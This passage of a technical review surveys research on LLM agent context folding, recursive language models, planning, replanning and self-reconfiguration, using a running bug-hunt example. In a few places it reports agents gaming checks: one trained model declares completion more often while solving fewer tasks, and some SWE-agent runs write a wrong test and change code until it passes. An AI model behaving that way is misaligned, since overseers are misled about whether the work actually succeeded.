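| Folding, untrained | 32,000 | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Folding, trained with GRPO | 32,000 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, trained with FoldGRPO | 32,000 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

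The summarising and folding agents could use up to ten contexts of 32,000 tokens, which gave them the same total token allowance as the larger ReAct agent.

On BrowseComp-Plus, ordinary reinforcement learning produced the largest gain, raising the folding agent's score by 14.7 points. The same training raised the summarising agent's score by 14.1 points, so little of that gain came from branching. With equal training, the folding agent scored 4.0 points higher than the summarising agent and 2.7 points higher than the long-context ReAct agent. The penalties added another 5.3 points to the folding agent's score, increasing its lead over ReAct to 8.0 points.

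The test has only 150 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about eight points, and a lead of 4.0 points amounts to six questions. The full 9.3-point gap between FoldGRPO and the summarising agent also overstates the value of branches, because only the folding agent was trained with penalties. One of these, the penalty for failed tool calls, is unrelated to branching and could be used to train any agent.

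Some of the improvement also comes from extra work. As training went on, the folding agent made more tool calls, opened more branches and read more pages. On the hardest questions, its output grew from about 100,000 tokens to over 160,000.

On SWE-bench Verified, the folding agent did about as well as the long-context ReAct agent despite having a context limit a tenth of the size. It led by 0.6 points, or three tasks out of 500.

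The version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding*, renames the training method FoldPO. Its abstract gives no new accuracy figures. The original abstract claimed that the agent matches or outperforms the ReAct baselines, but the new one claims only that it "matches the performance of baselines" with an active context up to ten times smaller.

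Branching helped more when Sun and colleagues combined up to 50 easy questions into one task. The agent opened an average of 32.6 branches to answer 50 questions, although its training tasks had needed at most ten. Such a task is close to ideal for branching because no question depends on the answer to another.

### Results from other groups

Two groups have retrained folding agents on much smaller models, each as a baseline for its own method. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training, the folding agent scored 42.8% and a ReAct agent with the same context limit scored 41.5%. The folding agent searched or opened documents 12.8 times per question, compared with 5.4 for ReAct.

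Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCAD*, also trained a 4-billion-parameter model. On their selection of BrowseComp-Plus questions, FoldGRPO scored 17.2% and ordinary GRPO without folding scored 19.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs. But across 11 sets of questions, FoldGRPO averaged 39.6%, compared with 36.3% for ordinary GRPO.

Xia and colleagues included an untrained folding agent in their comparison of context rules. It had the highest average score of the seven methods with Qwen3.5-397B (64.9%, two points above the best rule) but the lowest with GLM-4.7 (57.5%, though still above plain ReAct). On BrowseComp, 42.6% of GLM-4.7's runs ended without an answer. Branching without training seems to require a model that already divides tasks well.

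Some models hardly ever branch. When Li, Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B the original folding prompt on SWE-bench Verified, it opened a branch in only 2 of 1,500 runs. Nearly all its runs hit the context limit, and it solved 31.7% of tasks. A new prompt with instructions to split each repair into small steps, each with a result the model could check, such as one edit or one test run, raised the score to 49.5% without training. Training with the original prompt raised it only to 43.3%.

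Training with the new prompt then lowered the score to 45.2%. In training, a successful repair earned a reward only if the agent formally declared that it had finished, whereas the final test graded whatever code the agent left behind. The model learned to declare this more often but solved fewer tasks overall.

### Branches and sub-agents

A branch resembles a sub-agent, a separate agent that receives an assignment and reports back. Many coding harnesses offer sub-agents, and planner–worker systems are built around them. Branches and sub-agents differ mainly in what their context contains at the start.

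| | Context-Folding branch | Ordinary sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Created | On demand, with instructions the model writes at the time | On demand or from a predefined role |
| Sees at the start | The whole main thread and the new instructions | Its own instructions and the assignment |
| Prompt cache | Reuses the main thread's cache | Can't reuse the main thread's cache |
| Order | One at a time | Often several in parallel |
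| Nesting | None | Depends on the harness |

A sub-agent has only the information in its assignment, while a branch already has the main thread's earlier findings. In the bug hunt, the main agent would have to describe the bug, the error message and the relevant files before a sub-agent could check the parser. Wu, Zhao and colleagues' system works this way, so the main thread has to restate earlier findings in each assignment that needs them.

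Sharing the main thread also has a disadvantage. If the main thread holds 50,000 tokens, every branch starts with all of them and rereads them at each step, including any misleading text. A sub-agent avoids this by starting with a clean context. The advantage of a branch therefore depends on keeping the main thread short, which FoldGRPO's first penalty encourages.

Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, tested when a separate context helps. They gave agents packages of reusable instructions for 64 long tasks. In one condition the agent loaded the instructions into its own context, and in the other it passed the work to a sub-agent that had them. With the original, human-written packages, sub-agents did no better than the single agent and sometimes did worse. Most of those packages didn't specify what information the sub-agent needed or what it should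 return.

The researchers then generated packages from successful runs, with step-by-step procedures and clear inputs and outputs. Sub-agents did better with these packages, especially when using smaller models. With the stronger models, they also lowered peak context on over 80% of tasks. Total token use was substantially higher, partly because the main agent had to repeat information. The new packages differed from the old ones in content as well as format, but the comparison suggests that delegation works best when the agent can state in advance what the sub-agent should return.

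Sun and colleagues found that letting their agent run branches in parallel made little difference to its score. The parallel version read 110 pages per question instead of 80, but scored 61.3%, about the same as the ordinary version. They suggest that these questions need one long line of search, and that parallel branches might help more with broad searches.

### Recursive Language Models

Context-Folding deals with text the agent produces as it works. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, address inputs that are too long or too complex to read in one go. A recursive language model (RLM) keeps the input outside its context and writes code that calls a model on parts of it:

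1. The harness starts a Python session and stores the input there as a variable.
2. The main model, called the root, sees only basic facts about the input, such as its length and first few words.
3. The root writes code that searches the input, splits it up and sends pieces to other model calls.
4. The code saves the replies as variables. The root sees only a shortened version of anything the code prints.
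5. When the code stores a final answer, the harness returns it.

The harness moves the input out of the context automatically, but the root chooses how to divide it, so the approach is largely model-driven. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) reproduces a prompt for one such system. The system gives the root one function for a single model call, another for many calls at once, and others that start further RLMs. The harness cuts off printed output after about 20,000 characters.

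Suppose the bug hunt includes a log of 10 million tokens. A short loop could split the log into 500 pieces, ask a model to look for signs of an encoding error in each, and save the replies in a list. The root might then read only the replies for the three pieces where the model found such signs. An agent with `branch` would have to write 500 separate calls, and all 500 messages would enter its main thread.

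The clearest benefit appeared on OOLONG-Pairs, a test that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab adapted from an existing benchmark. Its 20 questions require comparing nearly every pair of entries in a dataset of about 32,000 tokens. The data fit easily in GPT-5's window, yet GPT-5 alone and an agent that compacted its context each scored 0.1 out of 100. An RLM with GPT-5 as the root scored 58.0 when it could call the smaller GPT-5-mini on parts of the data. The average cost per question rose from $0.16 to $0.33.

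The RLM still scored 43.9 without any model calls on parts of the data, so much of the gain came from handling the input with code. Letting the called models be RLMs that could make their own calls, down to a third level, raised the score further, to 76.0.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) also shows theoretically that recursion with a fixed number of levels can solve no more kinds of problem than summarising within a single context, while deeper recursion can solve more. The result applies to a perfect model with limited space, so one level of branching may still help in practice. But it suggests that Context-Folding's ban on nested branches limits the kinds of problem the method can solve. Sun and colleagues list nested folding as future work.

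Real models make mistakes that spread through the levels. Qwen3-Coder-480B often wrote code with syntax errors, and its score on OOLONG-Pairs didn't improve with depth. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the RLM results, found that a second level lowered accuracy, and some questions took more than 700 seconds. In one case the model stopped searching the text and answered with physical constants from its training data.

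### When branching fails

Branches work badly when sub-tasks depend on each other. In the bug hunt, the agent might learn how the test suite loads its data while checking the parser. It will need that knowledge again if its next branch examines the code that writes files, but what it read in the parser branch is no longer in its context. The agent must either put everything useful into the message it returns to the main thread, which makes that thread longer, or reread the files.

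A branch can also uncover something that changes the whole task. Suppose the warning about text encoding at call 12 explains the bug but is unrelated to the parser. The agent would do best to return early and report it. Training against work outside the sub-task reasonably discourages the agent from investigating the warning inside the branch, but the rest of the task then depends on the agent noticing that the warning matters.

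If the message omits the warning, the agent loses it, because Context-Folding keeps no archive for the agent to search. Semenov and Dorofeev point out that the message, like any model-written summary, can also contain false statements. Asking for exact quotations and file locations in the message would make such errors easier to find.

Li, Cheng and colleagues point out that an agent can't resume a line of work after folding it. Their system, TreeFlex, saves each stretch of work as a point in a tree. The model gets a short summary of every point and chooses which one to continue from. For coding tasks, the harness restores the files as they were at that point, along with the original text of the steps that led there. If the agent writes a fix on the assumption that the parser isn't causing the bug, and the fix fails, it could go back to its investigation of the parser and continue from there.

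After training, TreeFlex solved 54.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 43.3% for the folding agent and 45.2% for the folding agent with the improved prompt. TreeFlex took 29.3 minutes per task, while the two folding agents took 6.4 and 10.0 minutes. The systems also used different prompts and tools, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from being able to return to earlier work.

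## Deciding when to plan and when to change the plan

To use branches well, an agent needs some idea of how its task divides into parts, which it can write down as a plan. In the bug hunt, the plan might be to reproduce the failure, find the fault in the file parser, fix it and run the tests. The agent has to decide whether a plan is worth writing, whether to adjust it as results come in, and whether to persist with a line of work that keeps failing or try something else. An agent can be good at one of these decisions and bad at another. For example, it might plan carefully at the start and then never look at the plan again.

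### What a plan costs

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe the choice as a trade-off. Let *c<sub>t</sub>* be the agent's context at step *t*, *p*<sub>*t*−1</sub> its existing plan and *p<sub>t</sub>* a new plan it could write. If *V* is the reward the agent can expect from then on, the expected gain from a new plan is

$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\big]$$

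The agent should write a new plan only when this gain exceeds the cost:

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

The token term rises with the length of the plan. Latency is the delay while the agent writes the plan, and it matters most for robots. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) limits the tokens and time for each of a robot's replanning calls, because the robot could be acting instead. The noise term covers instability, since an agent that keeps changing its plan may switch between sub-goals without finishing any of them. This does more damage when the plans are poor.

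Agents don't calculate any of these quantities. Paglieri and colleagues use the formulas to define what agents should learn in training. They also expect the gain from replanning to grow over time, as the situation moves away from the old plan's assumptions. Detailed plans go out of date faster than general ones.

Writing a plan adds little to the token cost of the bug hunt. Suppose that after call 30, with 60,000 tokens in context, the agent writes a 400-token plan alongside its next tool call. At the prices assumed earlier, writing the plan costs 2,000 units, and rereading it until call 60 costs about 1,500 more. One wasted call costs at least 8,000 units, so the plan pays for itself if it saves half a call on average. For an agent with a long history, instability is therefore a better reason to avoid frequent replanning than token cost.

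### Training a model to choose when to plan

Paglieri and colleagues tested planning in two text-based environments. One is Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures. In the other, the agent searches a network for a target but sees only nearby nodes.

In the first experiments, Llama-3.3-70B did best in both environments when prompted to plan at fixed intervals of intermediate length. In the network search, the agent that planned at every step doubled back the most, which supports the idea that constant revision causes instability. When prompted to plan only when necessary, the model often planned at every step or never.

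The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The 70B model played 1,024 games of Crafter, with a planning interval of 2 to 12 steps in each game and 16 different planning prompts. The small model learned to imitate these games. At each step it could write a new plan before its action or give only the action. A comparison model learned from the same games with the plans removed.
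2. **Reinforcement learning.** Both models then played the game themselves and received rewards for progress.

| Agent | Planning | Score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untrained | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, untrained | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, untrained | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
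| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, both stages | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, both stages | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

*Normalised scores in Crafter.*

After both training stages, the agent that chose when to plan scored 0.089 higher than the one that never planned. It also slightly outscored the best 70B agent while producing 85% fewer output tokens, although the 70B model had not been trained on the game. Without the supervised stage, planning made the small model worse.

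Reinforcement learning also made the agent plan less often and more briefly. According to a judge model, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16% after fine-tuning alone. It replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as a new threat, up from 35%. It neither finished the remaining 39% in time nor had a clear reason to drop them.

Part of the benefit may come from learning with plans rather than from writing them during the game. The plans explained the teacher's actions, so the planning model had more to learn from than the comparison model. When the researchers penalised plan tokens during reinforcement learning, agents planned less and scored about the same. The trained agent could also follow plans written by a person, and with these it collected a diamond and completed the game after about 20 attempts, which it never did alone.

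The best planning frequency also depends on the model. Without training, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in the network search with no plan, or with one plan at the start, than with frequent planning. All these models are now old, and a game with short actions is quite different from repairing software.

### Full plans on newer models

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of planning on newer models. One agent chose each tool call after seeing the previous result. The other wrote every call in advance and replanned only when a call failed or returned nothing. The tasks included GrailQA, which requires database queries, and sets of HotpotQA questions, which require Wikipedia searches.

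| Task and model | Full plan | Step by step | Input tokens, step by step relative to full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA, GPT-5-mini | 80.4% | 78.2% | 2.3 times |
| GrailQA, Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 3.6 times |
| GrailQA, Qwen3-235B | 72.2% | 74.0% | 1.6 times |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini | 60.5% | 59.3% | 1.8 times |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3 Flash | 54.5% | 51.9% | 1.9 times |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 1.4 times |

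Otani and colleagues conclude that working step by step has no consistent advantage on well-defined tasks, although Qwen's result on HotpotQA is a clear exception. A prompt cache would reduce the savings.

These tasks suit full plans because the agent can usually tell from the question which queries it needs. A debugging agent, however, often can't choose its fifth call until it has read the result of the fourth. Otani and colleagues also expect step-by-step work to remain better for exploratory tasks.

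### Splitting a step only after it fails

An agent can also start without a detailed plan and add detail where it runs into trouble. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, introduced this approach, called as-needed decomposition:

1. An executor model attempts the whole task and ends by reporting "task completed" or "task failed".
2. If it reports failure, a planner model divides the task into a few sub-tasks, typically three to five.
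3. The planner joins the sub-tasks with AND if all of them must succeed, or with OR if one is enough.
4. The harness applies the same procedure to each sub-task, down to a maximum depth.

To put a clean mug on a desk, for example, the agent might need to find a mug, clean it and put it down. If it can't find one, the planner splits only that step into two alternatives, looking on the countertop or looking in the cabinet. The harness calls the planner when the executor judges that it has failed.

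| GPT-3.5 agent | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebShop (online shopping) | TextCraft (crafting recipes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3% | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| ReAct with repeated attempts | 47.8% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Fixed plan, then execution | 43.3% | 17.0% | 27.0% |
| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44.0% | 52.0% |

Repeated attempts helped little, so ADaPT's advantage doesn't come simply from trying more often. The fixed plan did badly when one of its steps was too hard, because the agent couldn't revise the plan.

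Later systems revise more of the plan. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) lists several, including Plan-and-Act, which revises the plan after every step, and ReCAP, which uses results to revise the remaining steps. TodoEvolve learns to create and revise a planning system for each task. *HTN-Orchestrate* argues that such methods still do little to represent which sub-tasks must come before others.

As-needed decomposition can fail when the approach is wrong. If the executor can't find a fault in the parser, the planner may split that step into five smaller searches of the parser, even if the fault is elsewhere. A plan that used OR to join searching the parser with searching the code that writes files would avoid this, but only if the planner thought of both at the start.

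### To-do lists and progress files

In many coding agents, the plan is a list that the model can edit. Barbaste and colleagues count a to-do tool among the conventions that coding harnesses share. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a tool helps. The study's harness prompts the model for a plan on the first turn, and the model can change it later with `update_plan`. The harness stores the plan separately, so compaction can't remove it. It adds the current version to the end of each request, so changing the plan leaves the cache for earlier text intact.

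The researchers ran four models with and without this tool and its instructions, and kept everything else the same.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, without → with plan | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench 2.1, without → with plan | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
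| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

Only the smallest model's gain on SWE-bench Verified was statistically significant. Without a plan, that model usually stopped after about five turns, and 68.6% of its runs ended before it had edited any code. With a plan, this share fell to 27.8%. For the two strongest models, the plan mainly saved money, because they spent fewer turns checking their work after an edit. Fan and colleagues call those checks redundant, but success rates were slightly lower with the plan, so some of the checks may have been useful.

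*DCAS* (2026) found that planning helped another small model. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in Claude Code without planning and 48.2% when it planned first. A plan from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its result by about 15 points, so the quality of the plan mattered more than having one.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models and found that a poor plan can be worse than none. The plan in the standard prompt is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and validate the fix. All four models solved fewer SWE-bench Verified issues without this plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when only the validation step was left out, even though it often validated its fixes when it had no plan. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret, because many of its runs under altered plans ended in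 malformed tool calls.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved all four models' success rates. The reminder left the plan unchanged, so it helped the agents follow it without the instability of constant revision.

A plan can outlast a context reset if the agent keeps it in a file. Anthropic's written handover for Sonnet 4.5 and the progress entries in Zhu and colleagues' notebook both work this way.

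Developers also save plan files with their code. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that these plans most often cover implementation steps, the files involved and how to test the result. Whether the plans improve the work is still unknown.

Planning tools can also create problems. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that could switch into a planning mode in which it couldn't edit files. The agent sometimes failed to switch back, so a person had to intervene. The developers moved planning to a sub-agent limited to read-only tools, which returns a plan file for the user to review.

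### Exploring before planning

An agent that plans at the very start knows little about its surroundings. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, address this with a method called Map-then-Act:

1. The agent explores a set of training tasks and writes down general rules, such as which commands work. It does this once per environment.
2. Before each new task, it explores the setting and records where things are and what it can do with them. It stops when it is finding neither new facts nor unfamiliar situations, or when it reaches a step limit.
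3. It carries out the task with both sets of notes in its context.

On ALFWorld, this raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B from 58.5% to 71.5%, and that of the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 96.6% to 99.6%. Exploration counted toward the same step limit the ReAct agent had. However, the ReAct agent didn't have the rules from the training tasks, so a fairer comparison is with a version of MAP that skips the first stage.

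| Qwen3 thinking model | ReAct | MAP without the training tasks | Full MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 58.5% | 64.8% | 71.5% |
| 8B | 69.3% | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| 32B | 78.4% | 82.3% | 84.0% |

Exploring the current task therefore added about 4 to 6 points. It may help more in unfamiliar settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games with no stated rules or goals, and Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress on them as a ReAct agent. With MAP, it did better in 22 of the 25 games. In the six games that Liu, Ye and colleagues highlight, it reached levels 2 to 4, up from level 0 or 1.

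*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) also found that agents wrote better plans after exploring a website. These plans matched human plans less often (56.1%, down from 60.6%), but the agents completed more of their sub-goals. Similarity to a human plan is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent can carry out its plan.

### Noticing that an approach has failed

Agents sometimes repeat an action that has just failed. In Otani and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call with the same arguments on 45.5% of HotpotQA tasks when it worked step by step, but on only 5.9% when it used a full plan. When the search tool considered only the top result, which made more searches fail, the rates rose to 66.9% and 13.9%. Otani and colleagues suggest that rewriting all the remaining steps makes the model reconsider its approach, whereas choosing only the next step makes a retry more likely.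 Some models rarely repeated calls under either method.

A harness can detect exact repeats with a simple rule. Fan and colleagues' harness reminds the model to change its approach after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. The rule doesn't detect an agent that rewords the same search each time or keeps trying different fixes for the wrong fault.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues saw the latter in SWE-agent. Some agents wrote an incorrect test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing the code to make it pass. Without a plan that required such a test, the same models sometimes went straight to a correct fix, although they may have remembered it from training. *RigorBench* (2026) found that coding agents tended either to recover from a failure immediately or to loop until time ran out. They also often failed to decline impossible tasks.

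These findings don't establish why agents persist. An agent might favour an approach because it has already put effort into it, as people often do, or because its context is full of text about that approach. The long search based on Coca-Cola in Zhu and colleagues' example fits either explanation. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving two agents the same evidence but leaving the failed attempts in only one agent's context.

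Some agents change course when the situation changes. Liu, Ye and colleagues moved objects partway through ALFWorld tasks. A 4B model trained on explore-first runs scored 79.5%, down from 87.1%, while one trained on expert solutions scored 64.8%, down from 78.2%. The explore-first model searched again more often and needed fewer extra steps.

Unexpected events can also be an efficient trigger for replanning. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) studied agents that share a task with a partner. An agent that replanned when its partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations earned about as much reward as one that replanned every ten steps, while replanning far less often.

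### Replanning in the bug hunt

At call 30, the agent learns that the parser passes all its tests. It had planned to find and fix a fault in the parser, so it should now change its plan, but most of these triggers wouldn't make it do so.

| Trigger | Effect at call 30 |
|---|---|
| A tool call fails | None, because the tests ran and passed |
| The agent repeats the same call five times | None, because its calls all differed |
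| The agent reports that a step has failed | The planner may split the search of the parser into smaller searches |
| A fixed number of steps has passed | The agent replans only if a review happens to be due |
| A result contradicts the plan | The agent replans immediately |

The agent can keep the test that reproduces the failure and replace the rest of the plan:

1. Review the change made at call 20, which assumed a fault in the parser, and undo it if it isn't needed.
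2. Reproduce the failure with a file that triggers the encoding warning from call 12.
3. Check how the program decodes text before it reaches the parser.
4. Fix the fault and run all the tests.

The agent should write this plan before it compresses its history, because a summary written under the old plan might leave out the encoding warning.

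## Changing goals, tools and strategy during the task

A new plan often needs different tools and instructions. If the agent in the bug hunt started with instructions to repair the file parser and only the tools for that job, it may be poorly equipped to look for a fault elsewhere. Developers usually set an agent's instructions and tools before the task begins. *ToolSelf* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the working model change both during the task by calling a tool.

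### The five parts of a configuration

In ToolSelf, a stage is the stretch of work between two changes of configuration. The configuration for stage *i* is

$$C_i = (g_i, \sigma_i, T_i, K_i, m_i)$$

- **Sub-goal** (*g<sub>i</sub>*): what the agent should achieve in this stage.
- **Strategy** (σ<sub>*i*</sub>): instructions the model writes for itself, with an expert role to adopt and numbered steps to follow.
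- **Toolbox** (*T<sub>i</sub>*): at least two tools from a pool of six, which search the web, open web pages, run Python, run shell commands, edit files, and analyse documents and images.
- **Knowledge** (*K<sub>i</sub>*): what the agent carries over from earlier stages. This can be nothing, every saved summary, or a new digest of them.
- **Context mode** (*m<sub>i</sub>*): one of two rules for trimming the history within the stage. The basic mode keeps only the latest ten rounds once the context passes 25,600 tokens. The truncation mode shortens very long messages and replaces all but the latest ten tool results with placeholders.

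An ordinary ReAct agent has no separate sub-goal, and the other four parts never change. In ToolSelf, the model partly manages its own context. It decides when a stage ends, what to carry forward and which trimming rule to use, and the harness applies that rule.

### From one configuration to the next

1. The model reads the task and the list of tools and writes the first configuration.
2. The agent works towards the sub-goal in a ReAct loop. Besides its toolbox, it always has one tool for reconfiguring and one for ending the task.
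3. When the configuration no longer fits, the agent calls the reconfiguration tool. It might have finished the sub-goal, run out of ideas, or found that it lacks a tool or a fact. In the call, it summarises the stage, gives its reason and proposes the next sub-goal. It can also ask for changes to the other four parts.
4. The harness saves the summary. It returns the original task, the request, all the saved summaries, descriptions of all six tools, and instructions for writing a configuration.
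5. The same model writes the next configuration, with the history of the stage still in its context.
6. The harness starts a new stage with this configuration and an empty history.

The agent sees the full list of tools only at step 4, and it can't call a listed tool until that tool is in its toolbox. Zhou and colleagues chose this design to keep configuration instructions from interfering with ordinary work.

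Once the agent in the bug hunt has ruled out the parser at call 30, it could reconfigure as follows.

| Part | Old configuration | New configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-goal | Find and fix the fault in the file parser | Find where the program decodes text wrongly |
| Strategy | Read the parser, change it and run its tests | Reproduce the failure with a file that triggers the encoding warning, then trace how the program decodes it |
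| Toolbox | Shell, file editor | Shell, file editor, Python |
| Knowledge | None | The parser passes its tests, the exact error message, the encoding warning from call 12, and the possibly unnecessary edit from call 20 |
| Context mode | Truncation | Truncation |

If the summary at step 3 leaves out the encoding warning, the agent can add it to the new configuration at step 5, because it can still see call 12. It can no longer do this after step 6.

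ToolSelf loses the prompt cache at each change, but this costs little because the new context is short. Suppose the request and the configuration take 500 tokens each, the harness returns 2,000 tokens, and the new stage starts with a context of 2,500. At the prices assumed earlier, the change costs about 19,000 units, and the savings cover that cost by the fourth call of the new stage.

### How ToolSelf is trained

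Zhou and colleagues first taught a small model to reproduce the tool calls, summaries, requests and configurations in successful runs by a larger model, Qwen3-235B. The larger model attempted 300 tasks with ToolSelf, and the researchers kept the 162 runs that succeeded, which averaged almost nine reconfigurations each.

The small model then attempted 624 more tasks four times each. For this stage the researchers used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a training method that needs only a label of success or failure for each run. Let *x* be one piece of a run, either the work in a stage or a configuration. KTO compares the probability of *x* under the model in training, *p*<sub>θ</sub>, with its probability under the model from the imitation stage, *p*<sub>ref</sub>:

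$$r(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Training pushes *r* up for every piece of a successful run and down for every piece of a failed one. If the bug hunt ended in a correct fix, training would reinforce the long detour into the parser as well as the decision to leave it. Zhou and colleagues accept this because a configuration can be judged only by what happens later. Over thousands of runs, good configurations should appear more often in successful runs. As written, both training objectives leave out the first configuration, so the model gets no direct feedback on how it sets up a task.

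### The results

| Qwen3-8B agent | FRAMES | xbench | GAIA, search-only subset | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed configuration | 21.0% | 6.0% | 19.4% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| ToolSelf, untrained | 49.0% | 15.0% | 41.8% | 35.2% | 35.3% |
| ToolSelf, after imitation | 54.0% | 23.0% | 43.7% | 35.8% | 39.1% |
| ToolSelf, after both stages | 58.5% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 44.2% | 45.3% |

FRAMES and xbench contain research questions that require evidence from several sources. The average counts some questions twice because it includes both GAIA and its search-only subset.

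The paper's headline gain of 28.8 points is the difference between a trained agent and an untrained one. Zhou and colleagues didn't train an agent with a fixed configuration on the same tasks, so the 18.8-point gain without training is better evidence for reconfiguration itself. Some of the training gain on FRAMES may also come from practice, because most of the training tasks came from that benchmark. The gains on xbench and GAIA are harder to explain that way.

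Untrained ToolSelf also helped larger models. MiniMax-M2.5, with 230 billion parameters, rose from 33.3% to 44.2% on GAIA. Qwen3-14B rose from 25.9% to 37.8% on average over the same four test sets and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues. On SWE-bench Lite alone, it rose from 13.3% to 17.8%.

### What the ablations credit

Zhou and colleagues tested a version in which a separate copy of the model wrote each new configuration. The copy received everything the harness returns at step 4 but not the history of the stage. Average scores fell by 6.1 points with Qwen3-8B and 4.3 points with Qwen3-14B, so the details missing from the summaries evidently mattered. But about three-fifths of the gain over the fixed configuration remained with both models. The test doesn't show that the working model has to write the configurations itself, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test a separate copy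 that had the full history.

Another test removed one part of the configuration at a time, using untrained Qwen3-8B on GAIA.

| Part removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2% |
| Strategy | 34.5% |
| Context mode | 33.9% |
| Toolbox | 33.3% |
| Sub-goal | 30.9% |
| Knowledge | 27.3% |

Knowledge mattered most, followed by the sub-goal. The other differences are too small to interpret. Over five repeated runs with Qwen3-14B, GAIA scores had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. If the smaller model varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so even the drop for knowledge could be partly due to chance.

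The two parts with the most support are notes carried across a reset and a statement of what to do next. Other systems provide both without letting the agent change its tools or strategy. The toolbox could help only a little, because there were only six tools to choose from. In the paper's software example, the agent kept the same two tools through all four stages. Narrowing the toolbox might matter much more for an agent with hundreds of tools.

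ToolSelf also made the agent work longer. On the hardest GAIA questions, the agent with the fixed configuration stopped after 7.6 steps on average, while untrained ToolSelf took 33.6. The fixed agent had room to continue, since its context averaged under 10,000 tokens in a 32,000-token window. ToolSelf reconfigured roughly once every two steps on GAIA overall, and each time the model had to write down what to do next. Writing this down may have been enough to keep a small model from stopping early. Regularly prompting a fixed agent to continue would test this explanation, but the study doesn't include that test.

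The extra work roughly tripled token use on GAIA, from about 9,500 to 30,300 per question. These totals apparently exclude tokens the agent rereads, since the fixed agent's total equals its largest context. For the easiest questions, ToolSelf's reported total is smaller than its largest context, so the figures may be unreliable.

Zhou and colleagues also report accuracy under different caps on the number of reconfigurations. Accuracy was 18.2% with at most two, slightly below the fixed agent's 19.7%, and rose to 32.7% with eight and 35.2% with thirty. On the easiest questions, the scores are identical at every cap of eight or more, which suggests that the researchers cut the same runs off at different points instead of rerunning the agent under each cap. If so, the score with two reconfigurations is low mostly because few runs had finished by then. An agent that knew it had only two might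 use them more carefully.

The comparisons with other systems are incomplete because only two of the eleven baselines have scores on all five test sets. ReSum, which only summarises at a threshold, got two-thirds of untrained ToolSelf's gain on FRAMES with Qwen3-8B but barely helped on xbench. OWL, in which a planner directs several workers, scored 21.8% on GAIA with the same model. All the detailed tests used small Qwen models from 2025 with low starting scores, and newer models may already do much of this planning without a special tool.

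### Agents that write their own tools

ToolSelf can't add a tool to its pool. A coding agent can, because it can save a script and run it whenever it likes. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, encouraged this in an agent that starts with only a bash shell. They took an existing harness, mini-SWE-agent, and changed two pieces of text:

1. The opening prompt explains how to write a tool as a Python script, and tells the model to make at least a simple one for editing files. Tools don't have to be useful for other tasks.
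2. After most commands, the harness adds a message to the result that asks the model to look back over its work and decide whether a new tool would help.

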